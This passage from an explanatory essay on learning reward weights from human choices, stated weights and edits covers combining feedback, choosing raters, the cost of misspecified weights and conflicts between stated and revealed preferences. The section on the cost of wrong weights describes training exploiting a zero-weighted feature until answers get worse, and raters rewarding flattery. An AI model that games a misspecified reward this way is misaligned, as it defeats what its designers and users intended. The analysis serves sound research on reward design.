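Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this idea to all kinds of feedback by treating anything a person does as a choice from a set of options. To interpret the choice, a developer has to specify what else the person could have done and which behaviour by the AI system each option corresponds to. The chance that the person chooses an option then rises exponentially with the reward of the corresponding behaviour, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

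In a pairwise comparison, the options are the two items on the screen. When someone switches a robot off, the options are less obvious, but she is choosing between stopping it at that point and letting it complete the planned movement. Similarly, if the pharmacist stops an answer halfway through, a developer could infer that she preferred the first half alone to the whole answer.

The same approach can handle instructions. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The instructions she could have given but didn't therefore help to show what she meant.

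To combine several kinds of feedback, the program multiplies their probabilities:

P(all feedback | reward) = P₁(first choice | reward) × P₂(second choice | reward) × …

Each kind of feedback has its own β, which describes how reliably people use it. A stated set of weights enters as one more factor, and the options are the sets the rater could have stated. The merging formula works similarly but uses bell curves, and 1/τ² measures how reliable the report is.

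The program can also calculate which kind of feedback would give the most information for the effort it takes. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations worked best early on, when the program had little information about the reward, and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning. Importance ratings might be useful at the same stage as demonstrations, since one rating applies to every pair of answers.

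Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the pieces of feedback are independent once we know the true reward. If the pharmacist picks answer A and then invents a reason to match, the program counts one judgement twice. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a program with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### Which rater to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less consistent rater can be more informative than the most consistent one, because her mistakes show how much better one option is than another.

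Their raters all share the same true weights but have different values of β, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater with a β of 10 picks the better answer practically every time, whether it leads by 1.2 points or 2.4. A rater with a β of 2 picks it 92% of the time when it leads by 1.2 points and 99% when it leads by 2.4, so over many judgements the frequency of her mistakes indicates the size of the lead.

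Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 raters, with consistency (β) between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. For each of 100 random comparisons, the program asked the rater whose answer should reduce its expected error the most. This gave more accurate weights than always asking the most consistent rater or picking one at random. The program usually asked consistent raters first, to determine which restaurant was better, and less consistent raters later, to estimate by how much.

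The advantage depends on knowing each rater's β beforehand. Otherwise, a 92% success rate could come from a small lead and a consistent rater or from a large lead and an erratic one. The advantage would probably be smaller if the program could choose the pairs, since a very consistent rater can reveal the size of a weight through trades that she finds nearly equal. It also depends on the rater's mistakes following the formula. Barnett and colleagues did not model systematic biases, so a rater who keeps overlooking the same feature would mislead their program.

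For weight questions, erratic reports have no such advantage, and the best person to ask is the one with the smallest τ. Morris and colleagues found no questionnaire that identifies people with good self-knowledge, so the developer would have to estimate τ from each rater's choices.

### Letting people edit the inferred weights

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested a form of merging on real people. Its program draws conclusions from a person's choices, states them in plain language, and lets the person correct them.

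The program first needs named features. A language model reads pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each one, then condenses the reasons into ten features, such as "emotional depth" for films or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. The language model then compares options on each feature, and a regression predicts the results from the numbers that represent each option's text. The program can then score every option on every feature without asking raters.

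About 450 people took part in an experiment on moral dilemmas, and about as many took part in one on films. Each person made 20 choices. Some only chose, and others also saw three statements about their preferences after every choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity". The statements were based on the features where the two options differed most. One group of these people could keep or remove each statement, and another could change it on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

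The program averages these responses into a stated weight for each feature. It then fits the person's weights by adding up three penalties:

total penalty = penalty on choices + (λ/2) × squared size of the weights + (μ/2) × squared distance from the stated weights

The last term is the same penalty as in the merging formula, with μ in place of 1/τ². Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how often the fitted weights predicted a choice left out of the fit.

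| Change | Gain on dilemmas, in percentage points | Gain on films, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Named features instead of ten random directions, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding statements to keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding statements to change on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first gain is little evidence of the value of words, because random directions are a weak baseline. Ten unnamed features from principal components analysis, a statistical method, predicted choices about as well as the named features for films and slightly less well for dilemmas.

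The other two rows are better evidence for merging, since the program had the same choices and features with and without the edits. The edits helped most after the first few choices and made little difference by the end, as the formula predicts. But people who edited statements gave as many as 60 extra responses. Because the experiment compared accuracy after equal numbers of choices, it doesn't show whether a few more minutes of choosing would have helped as much as the edits.

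The program gave the edits too much weight during the experiment. It used a μ of 2, while values between 0.01 and 1 worked best for the dilemmas. The gains in the table come from a later analysis that used some participants' data to choose the settings and other participants' data to test them. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the best settings differed between dilemmas and films, so a developer would need a small pilot study for each new topic.

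The values may be low because the edits were not independent of the choices. The program based each suggested statement on the choice the person had just made, so anyone who clicked through without thinking was repeating that choice. This might also explain why keeping or removing statements didn't help for films, though it doesn't explain the large gain for dilemmas.

When participants compared two profiles of their own preferences, they preferred the one that used their edits, even in the film group, where the edits had not improved predictions. They may have preferred it simply because they recognised their own corrections. Patel and colleagues' graders also approved a rubric that gave different scores from their own. A rater's approval of her inferred weights is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

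### What a wrong weight costs after training

An error in a weight matters more once training has raised the assistant's reward to the highest level it can reach. How much more depends on which combinations of features the assistant can achieve.

Each achievable answer can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. This model assumes that the best answers form a sphere, so each further gain on one feature means giving up more and more of the others. Training moves the assistant from the centre to the point on the sphere in the direction of the weights. If the weights used are at an angle θ to the true ones, the assistant achieves cos θ of the possible gain.

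Weights that are 10 degrees off therefore lose only 1.5%, those 20 degrees off lose only 6%, and those 45 degrees off lose 29%. For small angles the loss grows with the square of the angle, so doubling the precision (inverse variance) of every weight roughly halves the loss. Leaving out brevity puts the pharmacist's weights 16 degrees off and loses 4%, while equal weights lose 15%.

Errors in the weights matter less on the sphere than when the assistant has a fixed budget of ten points to divide among features, traded one for one. With a linear score, the best plan is then to put all ten points into the feature with the largest weight. If a colleague of the pharmacist has true weights of 0.52 for accuracy and 0.48 for clarity but reports 0.49 and 0.51, the assistant puts all ten points into clarity and none into accuracy.

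This lowers her own linear score by only 8%, because the two weights were nearly equal. She would probably mind more than that, since few people want clear answers with no effort put into accuracy. Suppose each further point is worth less than the one before, so that the value of a feature grows with the square root of its points. Putting every point into clarity then loses 32% compared with the best division. But putting every point into accuracy, which is the best choice under the linear score with her correct weights, still loses 27%. Most of the loss comes from assuming that every point is worth the same, and knowing her own weights better would not correct that assumption.

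A weight of zero is the most dangerous error, because training will reduce that feature by any amount for the smallest gain elsewhere. The harm from the pharmacist's omission of brevity depends heavily on which trade-offs are available.

| What the assistant can achieve | What it does when brevity has no weight | Cost on her true weights |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a sphere | Puts slightly too much into the other features | 4% of the possible gain |
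| A fixed budget, traded one for one | Spends everything on accuracy, as she would want | None |
| A fixed budget, where one point of accuracy costs as much as four of brevity | Spends everything on accuracy, although brevity is the better buy | 25% of the possible gain |
| Answer B with one more point of accuracy and no brevity at all | Accepts the change | The score falls from 8.2 to 7.4 |

In the last row, training makes the answer worse than it was at the start. The ten-point scale limits the damage here, but real answers can keep getting longer.

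Even a rough correction can prevent this. The trade gains 0.6 for accuracy and loses seven points of brevity, so training will discourage it if the weight on brevity exceeds 0.09 per point. After 16 comparisons of the most informative kind, a developer who assumed a τ of 0.5 would have a merged weight of 0.10 per point, which is half the true value but enough to keep the assistant's answers short. If the developer had assumed a τ of 0.2, the merged weight would be 0.03, and the assistant would make the trade.

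Weights inferred from choices can be wrong in the same way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a reward inferred from pairwise choices as another approximation of what the designer wants. If the two answers in each pair a rater judged were similar in length, her choices reveal as little about how she values very long answers as her stated weights do.

### When words and choices conflict

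So far, "true weights" has meant the weights that govern the rater's judgements, but perhaps an AI system should follow something else. The pharmacist may say that brevity matters and still keep choosing long answers.

The case for following choices is that people make them about actual answers, whose benefits and drawbacks they can see. A statement may only repeat a general theory about what makes a good answer. People can also easily say that everything matters when they don't have to give anything up. And a developer who overrules people's choices in the name of their real values takes on a lot of power. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether such "true" values exist at all, whether correcting for biases might remove useful information, and whether someone could abuse the corrections to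 discard inconvenient feedback.

One reason to follow what raters say rather than what they choose is that choices also reflect haste, habit and whatever the rater failed to notice. Participants in the PRISM follow-up rewarded flattery, which few people would ask for. Another reason is that people can discuss, challenge and change a stated criterion. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue for putting inferred weights into words because nobody can contest a preference that exists only as numbers inside a model.

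People who want to influence the outcome can misreport either their weights or their choices. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. If she reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what she wants, but the median stays at 6 whatever she reports. People may be more tempted to exaggerate a stated weight than to misreport a single choice, because one weight affects every answer. A developer who combines weights from many people could therefore take the median for each feature.

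When a rater's stated weights conflict with her choices, which the developer should follow depends on the reason for the conflict. If the pharmacist says that brevity doesn't matter, but sees that she keeps choosing shorter answers and agrees that she prefers them, her statement was mistaken and the developer should follow her choices. If she sees that she keeps choosing longer answers and wishes she hadn't, her statement is the better guide. She may also have changed her mind or have no settled view.

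In some cases, neither the stated weights nor the choices should decide. The voters on LMArena who preferred unsafe answers may also have chosen what they wanted, but other people would bear some of the harm. A patient who takes the pharmacist's advice needs the answer behind it to be safe for him, whatever kind of answer she likes to read.

The merging formula can't settle any of this, because it assumes that reports and choices measure the same thing. Suppose the pharmacist wants to give brevity a weight of 0.4 but chooses as if the weight were zero. The average, 0.2, describes neither how she chooses nor how she would like to choose. Before averaging, a developer could show her answers from two assistants, one trained on her stated weights and one on her choices, tell her which is which, and ask which she would want her patients to use.
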